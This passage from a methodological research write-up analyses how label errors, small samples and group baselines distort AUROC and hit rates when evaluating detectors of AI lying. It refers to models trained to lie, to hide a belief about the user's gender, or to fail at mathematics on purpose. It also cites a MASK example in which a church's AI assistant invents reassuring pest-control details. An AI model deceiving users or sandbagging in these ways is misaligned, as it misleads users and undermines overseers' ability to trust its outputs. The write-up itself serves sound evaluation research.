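Cooney and colleagues tried to answer part of the objection by testing whether their models trained to lie held the hidden belief outside the training data. On new questions where the user's gender was relevant, the models acted on the trained belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. An earlier model from other researchers, trained to think the user was female, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is circular, because the test can only include lies that someone has already found a way to detect.

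### What random label errors do

Suppose a share a of the cases labelled bad are really good, and a share b of those labelled good are really bad. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves an equivalent formula. It can be derived by drawing one case labelled bad and one labelled good at random. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b) both labels are right, and the chance that the case labelled bad scores higher is the true AUROC. With probability ab both labels are wrong, and that chance is 1 minus the true AUROC. Otherwise the two cases are really of the same kind, and the chance is 0.5. Weighting each chance by its probability and adding the results gives the formula. The paper also shows that balanced accuracy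 shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor.

Cooney and colleagues audited one part of Liars' Bench, in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. The dataset labels a wrong answer a lie if the model answers correctly when the question seems innocent but wrongly when a right answer would help someone do harm. An automated checker disagreed with the answer key for 13% of the transcripts labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, 1 − a − b would be 0.53. A perfect detector would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.77, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.71 (own calculations).

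The real damage is probably smaller. If a model believes a wrong answer, gives it when the question seems innocent and abandons it under pressure, it is still saying something it doesn't believe, so the label holds even though the answer key is wrong. The label is more doubtful if the model was guessing, and models plausibly guess more often on faulty questions. The checker also makes mistakes. In another version of the dataset, it called only one label outright wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct.

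Wrong labels do more harm at strict thresholds. With the audit's error rates, 13% of the cases labelled honest would be lies. A perfect detector scores all of these above the truly honest cases, so a threshold that flags only 1% of the "honest" group catches one lie in 13. The observed hit rate would be about 5% (own calculation).

Label errors might explain why the hit rate for false claims in *AgentDecept* rose from 19% at 1% false alarms to 57% at 2% and 100% at 5%. If 4.2% of the cases labelled harmless were really deceptive, a perfect detector would have the same AUROC as that probe, with hit rates of 24%, 48% and 100% at those false-alarm rates (own calculation, ignoring the difference between turns and runs). Nobody has shown that these cases were mislabelled, but reading the highest-scoring harmless turns would test this, and that check takes little effort for any detector.

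Label errors also distort AUROC more when bad cases are rare. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula for labels that each flip with probability p, which is observed AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p. It assumes equal numbers of good and bad cases, and with 5% of labels flipped it gives a perfect detector a score of 0.95. If only 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, flipping 5% of the labels moves 45 honest transcripts into the deceptive group and 5 deceptive ones into the honest group. Nearly a third of the "deceptive" group is then honest, and a perfect detector scores 0.84 (own calculation).

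A single wrong label can noticeably change the AUROC in a small test. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the average effect of random label errors and notes that the worst case stays severe however good the scores are. If a test has 37 deceptive transcripts and someone mislabels the lowest-scoring honest transcript as deceptive, an AUROC of 0.98 falls to 0.95 (own calculation).

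### When label errors follow the scores

Random label errors shrink every detector's AUROC by the same factor, so with enough data the best detector still ranks first. This no longer holds if the errors depend on something that also affects the scores.

Answer length is the best-documented example. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence measures while changing only how answers were marked right or wrong. The probability a model assigns to a whole answer falls with every added word, so long answers get low confidence. Marking answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, a popular method, also penalizes length. A long but correct answer then gets both low confidence and a "wrong" mark, which looks like good discrimination. With this marking method, even answer length was a competitive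 confidence measure, but it ranked last when a language model marked the answers.

Cacioli found a similar distortion, and correcting a marking program that failed long answers lowered Mistral's type-2 AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792.

The size of the distortion depends on which cases are mislabeled. For the monitor with a d′ of 2 and a true AUROC of 0.92, mislabeling a random 16% of each group lowers the observed AUROC to 0.79. If the mislabeled cases are instead exactly those the monitor gets wrong at a neutral threshold, the observed AUROC rises to 1 (own calculations).

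Labels from a language model carry this risk when the detector is a similar language model, since both may miss the same lies. MASK shows that this risk can be hard to avoid. In one MASK scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The assistant admits that they do, but invents reassuring details, including a professional pest control service. MASK's procedure checks only what the assistant says about whether the staff know, so it labels the answer honest. A language model that read the whole transcript classified the answer as deceptive, and Smith and colleagues often agreed with that model over MASK. But if the model's verdicts became the labels, it would score 100% as a detector.

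Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately with labels from several judges and prompts, then averaging. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in the result. The paper also shows that relying on a single choice of labels can make a method look much better. One confidence measure, the lowest probability of any token in the answer, ranked in the top three on 12.5% of question sets with averaged judges, but on 50% with whichever marking method suited it best. Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, so people still need to check a sample of the labels.

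### How many cases a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a 1% false-alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely, because it depends on the few good cases with the highest scores. The table shows exact binomial intervals for the true false-alarm rate when a developer sets a threshold that 1% of the good cases in a sample exceed. The last row shows the hit rates that a monitor with a d′ of 2 could have within those intervals, assuming equal spreads (own calculations).

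| Good cases in the sample | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in the sample | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% interval for the true false-alarm rate | 0.03–5.4% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Possible hit rates | 7–65% | 28–46% | 34–40% |

A sample of 100 good cases is too few to set a threshold precisely. Keeping the upper end of the interval for the false-alarm rate below 2% takes about 800. If the threshold is already fixed, showing with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is under 1% takes 299 good cases with no false alarms (own calculations).

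Fewer bad cases are enough, because hit rates are rarely so close to 0 or 100%. If a detector catches half of them, the 95% interval for its hit rate is 36–64% with 50 bad cases, 40–60% with 100 and 45–55% with 400 (own calculations).

Cooney and colleagues had 78 questions about the hidden belief and 80 control questions for the models that hide the user's gender, and 50 of each for the models that fail at mathematics on purpose. A detector that raised no false alarms on 80 controls could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 4.5% (own calculation). These sets are too small to confirm, for any one model, that a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate achieves it.

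AUROC needs fewer cases because it uses every score, but the size of the smaller group still limits its precision. With 50 good and 50 bad cases, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.10. Raising the number of good cases to 5,000 narrows this only to about ±0.07 (own calculations).

These figures assume that the cases are independent. Cooney and colleagues' main test of prompted lies has about 5,000 samples from only 128 prompts, or about 39 per prompt. If scores from the same prompt have a correlation of just 0.1, the effective sample size is 5,000/(1 + 38 × 0.1), or about 1,040 (own calculation). The safest way to calculate the interval is to resample whole prompts rather than single answers.

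### Perfect records and meta-d′

The usual fix for hit or false-alarm rates of 0 or 1 is the *log-linear correction*, which adds half a case to each count of flags and one case to each total. Analysts should apply it to every detector in a comparison, including those without extreme rates. The correction makes d′ finite, but for a detector with a perfect record, the value depends only on the size of the test: 4.0 on 20 good and 20 bad cases, 4.7 on 50 of each and 5.6 on 200 of each (own calculations). Reporting the counts and a lower limit for d′ is more honest. With a perfect record on 50 of each, the true hit rate is probably above 94% and the false-alarm rate below 6%, which together imply a d′ of at least about 3.1 (own calculation).

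Estimating meta-d′ takes far more data than estimating d′. In Barrett and colleagues' simulations, the bias in meta-d′ roughly disappeared at 300 trials, but that is too few for a useful estimate. Mistral's M-ratio on the missing-word task had a margin of error of about ±0.12 even after 10,000 sentences. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so 300 sentences would have given roughly ±0.66, and a margin of ±0.05 would take more than 50,000 (own calculations). Comparing two language models by M-ratio therefore takes tens of thousands of two-choice questions, unless the difference between them is large.

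### When groups have different baselines

AUROC ignores a bias that applies equally to every case, but not a bias that varies between groups. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2 on each of two topics, but scores everything about the second topic 2 units higher, perhaps because medical transcripts contain more hedging than cooking ones. Honest transcripts then average 0 on the first topic and 2 on the second, while deceptive ones average 2 and 4. Within each topic the AUROC is 0.92. In the pooled data, a deceptive transcript on the first topic scores no higher on average than an honest one on the second, so those pairs are a coin toss. If all four groups are the same size, the pooled AUROC is

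(0.921 + 0.921 + 0.500 + 0.998)/4 = 0.835

A single threshold of 2 would catch half the lies on the first topic with a 2% false-alarm rate, and 98% of the lies on the second with a 50% false-alarm rate (own calculation). This is a bias problem, which a separate threshold for each topic would correct.

Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. If 10% of transcripts on the first topic and 90% on the second are deceptive, the same monitor has a pooled AUROC of 0.98. A monitor that can't detect deception at all but still scores the second topic 2 units higher gets 0.84 just by distinguishing the topics (own calculations).

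Confidence ratings have the same problem. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and always reports 90% confidence on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones. Its type-2 AUROC is 0.5 within each set, but 0.74 when equal numbers of easy and hard questions are pooled (own calculation). The ratings would help an operator find the riskier questions in a mixture, but the pooled score isn't evidence that the model can tell which of its answers to hard questions are wrong.

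Whether to report pooled or within-group values depends on how the operator will use the scores. If one threshold applies to all groups, the pooled value is relevant, provided that the test has the same mix of groups and the same share of bad cases in each as real use. Within-group values are the right ones if the operator knows each case's group and can set separate thresholds, and for any claim about what a detector has learned. Where groups are too small to give a stable AUROC each, an analyst can remove the offset between them by subtracting the average score of each group's good cases before pooling. Neither method works for a group with only good or only bad cases, because it has no pairs to compare.
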